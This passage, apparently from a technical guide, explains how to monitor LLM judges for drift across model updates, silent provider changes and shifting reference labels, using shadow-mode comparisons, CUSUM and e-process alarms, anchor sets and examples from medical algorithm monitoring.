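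The judge's agreement with human markers clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had instead expected "silent drift", in which a judge becomes stricter or more lenient but agrees with human markers as well as before. Correlation with the human marks was still a poor guide to strictness. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges in the study, although their average marks differed by up to 219 points.

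Having both versions mark the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. These results come from one commercial platform, so some of the shifts may be due to changes in how the platform ran the models.

Calibration can also increase wrong passes, the only errors that an audited error rate counts. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After Sunkavalli corrected the model's average score using 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which is a large improvement for the students.

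Other studies give little reason to assume that an upgrade helps. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared neighbouring models in two families on four sets of human judgments. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both when the next size up replaced the smallest Qwen3 model. None of the nine comparisons between consecutive MiniMax releases showed a significant difference. Two versions with equal accuracy can still give different verdicts, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different items. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that judges of search results could get worse when a newer model in the same family used an unchanged prompt, and traced some of these declines to overly strict readings of the criteria and superficial keyword matching.

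### Comparing versions on the same incoming items

A new version of the judge accepts different items than the old one, so audits before and after the switch cover different material. For a fair comparison, both versions have to judge the same incoming items, including those that the old version rejects. The team can do this by running the new version in the background while the old one still makes the decisions, which engineers call shadow mode.

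Suppose both versions judge 1,000 incoming items and agree on 940 of them. Any errors they share cancel out in the comparison, so the experts need to label only the other 60:

| Verdicts | Items | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version accepts | 35 | 26 | 9 |
| Only the old version accepts | 25 | 20 | 5 |

Out of 1,000 items, the new version accepts 9 wrong items that the old one rejected and rejects 5 wrong items that the old one accepted, so it accepts 4 more wrong items overall. If the old version accepts 800 items, 16 of them wrong, and the new version accepts 810, 20 of them wrong, the error rate rises from 2% to about 2.5%.

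The new version has higher overall accuracy, judging 31 of the 60 items correctly compared with 29 for the old one. It wrongly rejects fewer good items, but it wrongly accepts more bad ones, and those errors go unnoticed.

Testing the new version only on items that the old one accepted would be even more misleading. The new version would reject 25 of those 800 items, including 5 wrong ones. That would leave 11 wrong items in 775, an error rate of 1.4%. The new version would seem better because the test left out the 35 items that only the new version accepts.

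With only 60 labels, the result is still uncertain. If the two versions were equally good at stopping wrong items, each of the 14 wrong items in the table would be equally likely to fall in either row, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur 42% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues also used for their comparisons. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 fewer wrong items per 1,000 to 11 more.

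To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size, the team would need about 7,000 incoming items and 420 labels, which is less than a day's work for the auditors. If the team instead audited random samples of each version's accepted items, it would need about 15,500 audits per version, most of them on items where the versions agree.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, measures drift by the share of requests on which consecutive versions disagree, which is 6% in the example. The paper cautions that a disagreement isn't itself a failure, because the new version may be right, and uses disagreements to find requests that need inspection. If there are too many for experts to label, they can label a random sample and weight the results.

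*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. It uses confidence sequences, so the team can check the results as they arrive and stop once it can call the update safe or a regression. The method can also give a separate verdict for each kind of task. This is useful because an update can improve average performance without improving it for every group of patients, as Feng and colleagues point out in their work on hospital quality control.

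Random audits are still needed alongside a paired comparison, because the 60 labels can't reveal the 11 wrong items that both versions accept, and such errors might become more common later. Shadow mode also can't show how the writing model would respond to the new judge's feedback. At Netflix, for example, a new judge's reasons would change the next draft as well as the verdict.

### What to do with the monitor

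The team should restart the monitor when a new version replaces the judge. Earlier audits measured a different judge, and combining them with new ones can hide a problem. In an extreme example from *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, three versions of a judge gave the same eight outputs average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. The paper recommends fixing the version of both the model and its prompt, and never pooling results across versions.

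A monitor based on the running mean rate is affected most by old data, because a long healthy period under the previous version can delay its alarm by months. A CUSUM retains much less of that history, and the team can restart it with a headstart so that it alarms sooner if the new version is faulty from its first day.

The team then has to decide what to compare the new version's error rate with. One option is to estimate a new baseline, which takes days or weeks of audits. This makes the monitor sensitive to later changes, but it also makes the new version's initial error rate the standard, however high it is. If the rate was 4% throughout the baseline period, 4% would count as normal.

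The other option is a fixed ceiling, such as 3%, that applies to every version. It needs no new baseline, so it works from the first audit. If the new version's error rate is 4% from the start, a single bet against 3% reaches its alarm threshold of 20 after about 1,900 audits, or four days. But a ceiling can't be used to detect changes below it. A version that starts at 1% and later rises to 2.9% would let through 950 more wrong items a day without causing an alarm.

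A team can apply the ceiling from the first day and add a baseline monitor once it has enough data. It then has to split its allowance for false alarms between the two monitors.

Restarts also use up that allowance if the team wants to limit the chance of *ever* having a false alarm. To keep the total risk over all versions to 5%, the team can use the same shrinking shares as in the earlier scheme for daily tests, so that version k has a limit of

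5%/(k(k + 1)),

which falls to 0.07% by the eighth version. The alarm threshold for the gambler's wealth rises from 40 for the first version to 1,440 for the eighth, but this adds only about 450 audits, or less than one day, to the time needed to detect a rate of 4% against a 2% baseline.

An e-detector that guarantees only an average run length (ARL) doesn't need this division, because its bound on false alarms depends on the total number of audits, not the number of versions.

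### How small losses add up

A comparison with a limited number of labels can't prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one, so teams usually accept an update if it is unlikely to be worse by more than some margin. Suppose the margin is half a percentage point, and each new version is compared with the one it replaces. Eight updates that are each worse by the full margin would raise the error rate from 2% to 6%, or from 1,000 wrong items a day to 3,000.

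A monitor that sets a new baseline for each version might never raise an alarm during this decline, because the error rate is steady within each version. A monitor with a fixed ceiling of 3% would raise one after the third update, which takes the rate to 3.5%.

Medical researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how it happens when a trial only has to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. A slightly inferior treatment passes and becomes the standard for the next trial, where an even weaker treatment can pass. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin for "not much worse" partly on the original placebo-controlled trials, so that later comparisons keep some connection to the first evidence of benefit.

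Medical software can change much more often than a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, but in 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers make changes under an agreed procedure, without a new review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several such procedures in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

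Their simulated test began with a sensitivity and specificity of about 79%, the shares of patients with the disease it caught and of those without it that it cleared. Over 200 rounds, a developer proposed updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. The rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points on either measure if the other improved. When each update had to pass only against the latest approved version, about nine passed, and both measures fell to about 72%. When updates had to pass against the original version, both measures stayed at about 78%.

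Comparing updates only with the original version failed in another simulation, where the first version was weak and later versions alternately improved and declined. Almost every update beat the original, so the rule approved about 42 of them, including some that reversed earlier gains. Both measures ended at 75%, compared with 80% when updates had to pass against the latest version. A stricter rule that compared each update with every version approved so far did well in both simulations.

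The stricter rule was slower to adopt good updates. When every update was a large improvement, its specificity averaged about 75% over the whole run, compared with 77% for the rule that used only the latest version and 79% for approving everything. The stricter rule also assumes that the versions' relative performance stays fairly stable. When the better version kept changing, the rule approved updates that only looked better at the time.

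### Approving a series of updates

An audit team may lose access to earlier versions of the judge. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study because the provider had classed it as a legacy model. A team can prepare by storing a sample of incoming items with expert labels and each version's verdicts, then using that sample to compare any later version with the original.

Reusing the same sample creates another problem, because a developer who tries enough changes will eventually find one that does well on those items by chance. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem. The usual Bonferroni correction for the number of changes is valid but often too strict, because successive versions tend to make similar mistakes. The paper's methods account for this similarity and approved substantially more good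 updates while still controlling wrong approvals. A stored sample will also become less representative as the tasks change, so the team needs to add new items.

If each comparison uses fresh items, the team can divide its allowance for wrong approvals the same way it divides its allowance for false alarms. *Pay Only for Disagreement* does this and limits the chance of ever certifying an update that is worse than its stated tolerance allows. As with the monitor, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the required strictness. But if each tolerance is measured from the previous version, losses within tolerance can still accumulate, so the team also needs a fixed limit.

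*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) checked every proposed update against the same 5% maximum error rate. Of 191 updates, 47 exceeded the limit, and the check stopped all of them. It also stopped 14 that were within the limit. No version that passed had an error rate above 4.5%, so small losses across updates didn't add up to an error rate above 5%.

Updating less often also reduces the risk. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) schedule updates so as to limit the expected number that make performance worse. Frequent updates bring improvements sooner but create more chances of a decline. The best schedule has frequent updates when improvements are clear and longer gaps when they are small or unpredictable. An audit team could therefore skip a minor release whose benefit is too small to measure, instead of using part of its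 margin on it.

In simulations, Feng and colleagues (2019) found that automatic rules can't protect a system indefinitely without considerably slowing good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic procedure approving changes in between. A team with 500 audits a day could review its judge much more often, for example by comparing each month's error rate with the first version's initial rate.

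## What if the reference labels themselves have shifted?

Every monitor described so far assumes that the reference labels keep the same standard. Suppose the team has a reference judge, a stronger model, label the 500 daily audits instead of experts. Dobi and colleagues give the error rate that such a labeller measures as

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true error rate, r the share of wrong items that the labeller marks as wrong, and f the share of correct items that it marks as wrong. With a true rate of 2% and a perfect labeller, the measured rate is 2%. If r falls to 90%, the measured rate only drops to 1.8%. But if f rises from 0 to 2%, the measured rate almost doubles, as in the first section's example of stricter auditors.

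A slightly stricter reference judge could therefore set off an alarm even when the quality of the accepted items hasn't changed. A more lenient one is probably more dangerous. If the true error rate rises from 2% to 4% and the reference judge starts missing half the errors, the measured rate stays at 2%.

### Silent updates

A silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that affects its behaviour without public notice. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that the model itself may stay the same while the provider changes a safety filter, the hidden instructions or the way it routes requests. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer model names with a date or version number, but none gives customers a way to verify that the model behind a name is the one the company evaluated. Companies can also openly change the model behind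 a name that has no version. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a possible silent update to a fixed model version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In the experiment, an AI agent chose among eleven ways of answering and gradually favoured those that GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. In May 2026, the carryover was strong in all eight runs, averaging 1.18 on a scale where 0.5 is already substantial. In June, the same experiment gave exactly zero in all eight runs.

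Liu's conclusion that the model had changed without notice is an inference. Both batches went through a reseller's proxy, and a re-run on 27 June through a different service found the strong effect again, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting update. A connection or software failure could also have produced exact zeros in every run. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu discarded another set of GPT-4o zeros as a data artifact.

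Broader surveys give better evidence that such changes happen. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (connections through which a provider serves a particular model). They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first pieces of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Almost all were in open models hosted by outside companies. None were on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which included the GPT-4o version that Liu used, although the monitoring took place in 2025.

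*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses short prompts that a model is equally likely to answer with either of two first words, so even a tiny change to the model makes one word more likely than the other. It found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. In one case, the host's public changelog confirmed that it was now sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

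Both methods cost less than a dollar per endpoint per year, so they make a cheap first alarm. But they also react to hardware or software changes that may not affect a judge's verdicts, so the team has to test the verdicts themselves to find out whether they have shifted.

### Items that only the reference judge can move

The previous section used an anchor set to test an announced update before the switch. Li scores one continuously, since a silent update has no announcement. The method works like this:

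1. Before monitoring starts, set aside some items with human labels that will never change.
2. Have the reference judge score all of them, and record its average gap from the human labels.
3. During monitoring, regularly pick one anchor at random and have the current reference judge score it again.
4. Run an e-process that bets the gap has moved.

The gap doesn't have to start at zero, because a reference judge that has always been a little harsh is still consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, Li converts each gap to

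g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2,

and calls its starting average g₀. A gambler who bets that the reference judge has become harsher multiplies their wealth by 1 + λ(g₀ − g) after each anchor. Suppose the average gap was −0.10 at the start, so that g₀ is 0.45. If the reference judge now gives 0.5 to an anchor that people scored 0.9, g is 0.30, and a bet of λ = 1 gains 15%. Another gambler bets in the opposite direction.

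One dataset has five separate scores per item, such as correctness and helpfulness, so there are ten gamblers. Li allows a 10% chance of any false alarm, so one of the ten has to reach 100 to trigger an alarm.

A separate set of e-processes monitors the product. A cheap judge scores every item in the stream, the reference judge scores a random 30%, and the monitor uses the reference judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's, as described earlier. It tests for a fall of more than 0.05 in any of the scores on any topic.

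The items and human labels in the anchor set are fixed, so a worse product can't affect them. The anchor alarm can therefore help identify the cause of a fall in the product's scores. Li's rule waits for a set number of items W after a product alarm, called the guard window:

- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is "judge", meaning the reference judge.
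- If the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W items, the verdict is "system".

An anchor alarm alone also leads to a verdict of "judge". In the running example, "system" would cover everything else that can make accepted items worse, including the judge that accepts them, the model that writes them and the task mix.

If the reference judge hasn't changed, the chance of a wrong "judge" verdict is at most 10%, however long the window is. A longer window only delays a "system" verdict.

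### A race between two alarms

A stricter reference judge lowers the scores of both the anchors and the product, so both alarms may go off. The verdict is wrong if the product alarm comes first and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the window.

In one of Li's runs, the reference judge became stricter after item 300. The anchor alarm went off at item 735, before the product alarm at item 1,098, so the verdict was correct. If the product alarm had come first by the same 363 items, the product would have been blamed even with a window of 300 items.

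Using more anchors, scoring them more often or lengthening the window makes this mistake less likely. Having the reference judge score more of the product makes it more likely, because the product alarm then responds sooner to the faulty scores. A team that samples more of the product therefore also has to score more anchors or score them more often.

### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, all with human ratings. Li simulated each condition 60 times, with 1,200 items per run and any change coming after item 300. Unless stated otherwise, there were 200 anchors, and the reference judge scored one after every five items.

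The table shows how often the method correctly attributed a change to the reference judge.

| Change to the reference judge | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, slightly more lenient | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Artificial strict shift, window of 50 items | 60 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
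| The same shift with too few anchors | 12 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor alarm typically took about 500 items to detect the change, and the ten misses on TL;DR ended with a verdict of "none". But this was an easy test of attribution, because the product monitor tests only for falls in quality and a lenient reference judge raises the scores.

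The stricter prompt, a harder test, told the same model to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and up to 0.23 on TL;DR. The larger shift was easier to attribute because the anchor alarm came sooner. Li's abstract gives the TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the results table lists 120 runs.

Half of those 120 runs also included a real fall in the product's quality, and a verdict of "judge" still counted as correct. Li reasons that a changed reference judge makes the product alarm unreliable. This is sensible, but a team could correctly blame the reference judge and still overlook a real fault in the product. It would have to check the product again with labels it trusts.

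The last row of the table used only 50 anchors and scored one after every 20 items. In 48 of the 60 runs on HelpSteer2, a change in the reference judge was wrongly attributed to the product because the product alarm came roughly 300 items before the anchor alarm. If the anchor set is too small, the result can therefore mislead a team that trusts it.

When only the product got worse, the method gave the correct verdict in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly attributed the decline to the reference judge in two runs on each dataset. It also raised two false alarms on each when nothing had changed.

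### Other alarms on the same anchors

The table gives the figures from Li's comparison of the e-process with a rolling z-test and a Page–Hinkley detector, all using the same anchor scores. Each cell lists the HelpSteer2 figure first, then the TL;DR figure.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
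| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The first 97% is lower than the 60 of 60 reported above, apparently because this comparison excludes alarms that came before the change.

The z-test's typical delay for the new version on HelpSteer2 was 130 items, compared with 498 for the e-process, but 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms there came before anything had changed. Li calibrated Page–Hinkley on 60 simulated healthy streams, a small number for estimating a 10% false-alarm rate, so a different set might have given somewhat different results.

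### Cost and local faults

In Li's comparison, the method costs about 64% as much as having the reference judge score every item. Running the cheap judge on everything adds 12.5%, the 30% sample adds 30%, and the anchors add 20%. The total differs slightly from the sum of these because of rounding and some variation between runs. A cheaper version, at 21%, missed most real drops in quality.

Li also tried saving money by sampling more only when evidence of a fall builds up. The chance that the reference judge scores an item is

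π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × (current wealth/alarm threshold),

where π₀ is the minimum chance and the last fraction can't exceed 1. With a minimum of 10%, a gambler halfway to the threshold raises the chance to 55%. This keeps the guarantee, because the chance depends only on past results. But the savings were small. Without the cost of anchors, this rule missed 53% of falls at 28% of the full cost, while a constant 20% sample missed 50% at 33%.

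The product monitor had to test each topic separately. When one score fell on a single topic, a monitor that pooled the topics missed the drop in every run, even with a 30% sample. Separate monitors with the same sample detected it in about 72% of runs.

The anchor monitor pools the topics, so it has the same weakness. If an update made the reference judge stricter only on programming questions, anchors from other topics would dilute the change. A separate anchor monitor for each topic would fix this but would need more anchors and higher alarm thresholds.

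### What the tests leave open

Apart from the artificial shift, the changes in scoring came from real models, but Li collected the scores in advance and switched from one stored set to another during the simulation. A provider might instead introduce an update gradually or send only some requests to the new version, which would make the change harder to detect. The reference judges were also all Gemini models.

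The change also came early, after only 60 anchor scores. Li's gamblers set their bets using the average of all past gaps, and after months of normal scores, a day of unusual ones would hardly move that average. An audit team should therefore start new copies of the bet over time, as an e-detector does.

Shifts in the reference labels are also harder to detect when errors are rare. Li's strict prompt lowered scores on many items, but a reference judge can double a 2% error rate by changing its verdict on one correct item in fifty. A random set of 200 correct anchors would contain only four such items on average, and about one set in eleven would contain at most one. A team with yes-or-no audits probably needs a thousand anchors or more. It could also add borderline items, since the anchors only have to reveal a change, not represent the overall error rate.

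Anchors can also go out of date. Suppose all the anchors are history questions but most new items are about chemistry. A reference judge that is poor at chemistry would raise the audited error rate but score the anchors as before, so the verdict would be "system". That verdict means only that the reference judge still scores the old items the same way. Adding new anchors solves this, but the team has to calculate a new baseline gap each time it changes the set.

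### How Pinterest checks its labeller

Pinterest tests its model labeller on both old and new items. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of examples labelled by specialists, which the company regularly expands and publishes internally in numbered versions. The team periodically reruns the same model and prompt on the version used for the original baseline. Because the items are also the same, a worse result suggests a technical fault, such as a bug or a change in other software. The team also tests the model on the newest examples, where a worse result suggests that the model handles new kinds of content badly.

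Dobi and colleagues report that a new measurement goes live only if the model's results are close enough to the majority verdict of three human reviewers. After launch, the team draws items for random human checks in the same way as for the main sample, because examples chosen for convenience could give misleading values for r and f.

When the measured rate jumps, the team labels the same items again and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to specialists. If the labeller turns out to be at fault, the team estimates its error rates again and corrects the affected days with

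θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

This correction works like the one for a judge's acceptance rate in an earlier section, and it also fails if r and f are out of date. It also needs a lot of expert work when errors are rare. Suppose the measured error rate is 4% and, of 500 items that experts found correct, the labeller marked 10 as wrong. Then f could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%, which puts the corrected error rate between about 3% and 1%. The team would learn about as much by having experts audit 500 accepted items directly.

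Tian and colleagues don't report how often these checks have caught a fault. Even so, combining a fixed set, new examples and random human checks covers more possible faults than using the fixed set alone.

### When the experts' standard moves

Human auditors' standards can drift too. Auditors may become stricter after a serious complaint or more lenient when they are busy, and new auditors may interpret the guidelines differently.

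Exam boards face the same problem when they compare results from different years. One remedy is for current examiners to re-mark old scripts without seeing the original marks. If the new marks are lower, the standard has become stricter.

An audit team can check whether its reference labels have shifted by putting old items back into the daily queue with the old verdict and date removed. It then counts the items that experts used to call correct and now call wrong, and those that changed the other way. Ordinary inconsistency should make the two counts about equal.

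The old items should be a random selection from *all* past audits. If the team picked only items that had passed, every changed verdict would be from correct to wrong, and the auditors would seem to have become stricter even if they hadn't. The team should also leave out questions whose answers may have changed, such as who leads a country.

This test is slow if it uses only a few items a day. Suppose ordinary inconsistency changes 1% of verdicts in each direction, and a stricter standard increases the share that change from correct to wrong to 3%. The team would need to repeat about 720 audits to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a single test at the 5% level. At 25 a day, that would take about a month. It may be better to repeat a small number all the time and add a large batch when the audited error rate rises. The experts would need about a day and a half to repeat all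 720.

Sometimes the standard changes on purpose. When Pinterest changes a content policy, specialists relabel its existing examples under the new rules, and Tian and colleagues compare the old and new labels to see which ones changed. An audit team could likewise relabel a random sample of past audits to estimate what its baseline would have been under the new guidelines. It needs that estimate to tell whether a higher error rate comes from a stricter rule or a worse judge.

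### Reading the movements together

The next table compares the audited error rate with two tests on the anchor set. In one, the reference judge rescores the anchors, and in the other, experts relabel them without seeing the original labels. "Stricter" and "more lenient" mean relative to how each first scored the anchors.

| Audited error rate | Reference judge on anchors | Experts on anchors | Likely explanation |
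|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Steady | The accepted items have got worse, or the reference judge is making mistakes on new kinds of task. |
| Rises | Stricter | Steady | If the reference judge labels the audits, its change may explain the rise, but the items may also be worse. If experts label them, the rise is probably real. |
| Steady or falls | More lenient | Steady | If the reference judge labels the audits, it may be missing a real rise. |
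| Steady | Stricter | Steady | The reference judge has changed, but better items may be offsetting the effect, or the change may not affect current tasks. |
| Rises | Steady | Stricter | If experts label the audits, their new standard may explain the rise. If the reference judge labels them, the items are probably worse by the old standard. |
| Rises | Stricter | Stricter | Both may be following new guidelines, or the original anchor labels may be out of date. |
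| Steady | Steady | More lenient | If experts label the audits, they may be missing a real rise. If the reference judge labels them, the experts' standard has moved away from the one behind the audited rate. |

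## How many errors get through before an alarm, and what should follow it?

Any monitor needs some audits from after a rise before it can tell the rise from chance, and the judge keeps accepting wrong items in the meantime. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied how short this wait can be. Wang and Xie give the result as a formula. If the average run length (ARL) is very long, the best possible method has a worst-case delay of about

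ln(ARL)/D audits,

where D is the information per audit:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Here p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ is the rate after the rise. D is the average amount that each audit adds to a CUSUM's running sum after the rise, and it is 0.0079 for a rise from 2% to 4%. A CUSUM with threshold h always has an ARL above e^h, so a threshold of ln(ARL) is high enough for a target ARL. After the rise, the sum climbs towards that threshold by an average of D per audit. When false alarms are very rare, no other method can detect the rise much faster.

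*Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that the CUSUM is exactly optimal and not only in the limit. Exact optimality matters because the formula is a crude guide at the ARLs most teams would choose. The next table compares the formula with the approximate delay of a CUSUM built for each rise, using an audit rate of 1% and an ARL of 10,000 audits (20 days in the running example) for both.

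| Rise from 2% to | Delay by the formula | Items accepted by then | Extra errors | CUSUM's actual delay | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,160 audits | 416,000 | 4,200 | 1,000 audits | 1,000 |
| 4% | 1,160 audits | 116,000 | 2,300 | 410 audits | 820 |
| 10% | 110 audits | 11,000 | 870 | 60 audits | 500 |

The formula overestimates the delay here because it uses a threshold of 9.2. For a rise to 4%, a threshold of about 4.0 is enough, since the CUSUM's true ARL is nearly 200 times e^h. The gap between the formula's delay and the CUSUM's stays almost constant as the ARL grows, so the formula is accurate only when both delays are much longer than that gap. At more ordinary ARLs, the limit is the CUSUM's own delay.

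Even that limit assumes the team knows both error rates and gets every result immediately. The limit also implies that small rises can do more damage than large ones. A rise to 10% is obvious within hours, while a rise to 3% lets through about twice as many extra errors before anyone can be reasonably sure of it.

### More audits or more false alarms?

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 2.3/D audits to the delay. For a rise in the error rate to 4%, that is 290 audits, or 580 extra errors at a 1% audit rate. The audit rate has a larger effect, because detection takes roughly the same number of audits at any audit rate. The table gives the delay and the extra errors for a CUSUM after a rise to 4%, with 50,000 accepted items a day.

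| Audit rate | One false alarm every 320 days | One false alarm every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (100 a day) | 5.5 days, 5,500 errors | 8.5 days, 8,500 errors |
| 1% (500 a day) | 1.5 days, 1,500 errors | 2.1 days, 2,100 errors |
| 5% (2,500 a day) | 0.4 days, 400 errors | 0.5 days, 500 errors |

A team that does 500 audits a day can therefore make false alarms very rare if it accepts about 600 more errors per real failure. If it cut its audits to 100 a day, 4,000 more errors would get through per failure.

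### Results that come back late

These delays are measured from when the error rate rises, and they apply only if experts audit each item as soon as the judge accepts it. If the results take five days to come back, the alarm comes after 6.5 days instead of 1.5, with 6,500 extra errors instead of 1,500. Changing the threshold cannot recover those five days. Raising the audit rate to 5% would save only about one day, so the team would do better to clear the backlog first.

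Errors may also take longer to confirm than correct results. Suppose auditors pass good items on the same day but send suspected errors to a second expert, who takes three days. A chart that plots results by acceptance date will then always make the last three days look unusually good. The team can avoid this by leaving a day off the chart until all its audits are complete.

Hospital monitoring has much longer delays. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes the system in Bavaria, where hospitals have until the end of February to submit the previous year's data. A regulator then compares each hospital's annual average with a national target. Up to a year and a half can pass between an event and any response to it. Hospitals send some data during the year, but the date on a record is often when someone filled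 it in, and staff sometimes enter several patients at once. A CUSUM depends on the order of the results, so such records can create false clusters or hide real ones.

### Too few cases to see a change

With very small samples, even a large rise may not show up in the data. One of the Bavarian measures is the share of very premature babies who need surgery for a dangerous bowel infection, normally about 1.25%. Hubig and colleagues took seven patients a year as typical of a small hospital. At the normal rate, 92% of such hospitals would have no case in a year. If the odds doubled, 84% would still have none. An alarm triggered by a single case would miss the problem at all of those hospitals, and each year it would also go off falsely at 8% of hospitals with the normal rate.

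An audit team has the same difficulty with rare kinds of task. Seven audits have an 87% chance of finding no errors if the error rate is 2%, and a 75% chance if the rate doubles to 4%. Hubig and colleagues suggest combining several years of data for small hospitals and investigating individual cases alongside the chart. An audit team could likewise have someone read every error found in a rare kind of task instead of waiting for a pattern.

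They also ran CUSUM charts on real data from 2017, one for each hospital and measure, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Of the 261 charts, 34 raised an alarm. About 13 would have done so by chance even if every hospital had performed as expected. Other alarms may have come from hospitals that had always been worse than average, because two of the three measures used the Bavarian average as the baseline for every hospital.

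### A monitor that watched the wrong cases

More data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong source. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* simulates a company that uses automated evaluations to decide which product changes to make. If a change scores very well, the company releases it without further tests, and if it scores very badly, the company drops it. The company runs an A/B test on every other change, comparing users who get the change with users who don't. It considers 150 changes in each period.

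From the seventh period on, once scores pass a certain point, higher-scoring changes are worse for users. This can happen when developers learn to optimize for the evaluation. Of the changes released on their scores alone, 31% now do no good or cause harm, although the company had set a limit of 10%.

One monitor tracked the A/B test results and detected the problem in only 1.7% of the simulated runs, less often than it had raised a false alarm before the problem began (4.7%). It usually missed the problem because the A/B tests covered the middling changes, while most of the harm came from high-scoring changes that nobody tested. An audit team would make the same mistake if it checked only the items its judge was unsure about.

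In another version, the company ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes that it would otherwise have released untested. The same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three and a half periods. The company released about 19 changes per period, so detection usually took fewer than 30 audits. Over the rest of the run, the average number of harmful releases fell from 59 to 23. The 40% rate is high only because there were so few releases to sample.

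### What monitoring found in two medical algorithms

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. They analyzed 27.8 million past observations of 7.2 million veterans and found no significant change in performance from 2016 to 2018. Between 2016 and 2020, however, the share of flagged patients who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which they estimate added 18,288 false positives.

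Most of this decline seems to come from the patients rather than the algorithm. The score flags the riskiest tenth of patients each year, however many of them fall ill. Over the same years, the share of all patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell by about a fifth, from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the share among flagged patients fell by about the same proportion. The algorithm still caught about 48% of the patients it was meant to find. Staff still have to follow up the false positives, but retraining the algorithm might not remove them. Because each outcome takes 90 days to arrive, even a live monitor would have been three months behind.

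*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) reports a live test in Amsterdam of a model that predicts whether a blood test for bacteria will be positive, so that doctors can skip tests unlikely to find anything. The model ran in the background for a year and covered 3,035 emergency visits. Monthly control charts showed no loss of performance, although the share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its control limits. An alarm based on that share would have led to a needless investigation.

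The result is reassuring but weak, because there were only about 250 visits a month, of which about 34 had a positive test. The monthly score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without leaving the control limits, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed for months. Schinkel and colleagues say they would have considered shifting all the predicted risks up or down together if positive tests had become more or less common, and recalibrating the model if the mix of patients had changed.

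### Check the audits first

When an alarm goes off, the team should start by rechecking the audits, because this is quick. In the running example, where the CUSUM threshold is 6.7, an alarm 750 audits after the sum was last at zero depends on 32 recorded errors. A second expert can check all of them in a fraction of a day. If five of those items turn out to be correct, the sum falls from 7.4 to 3.8 and there is no longer an alarm.

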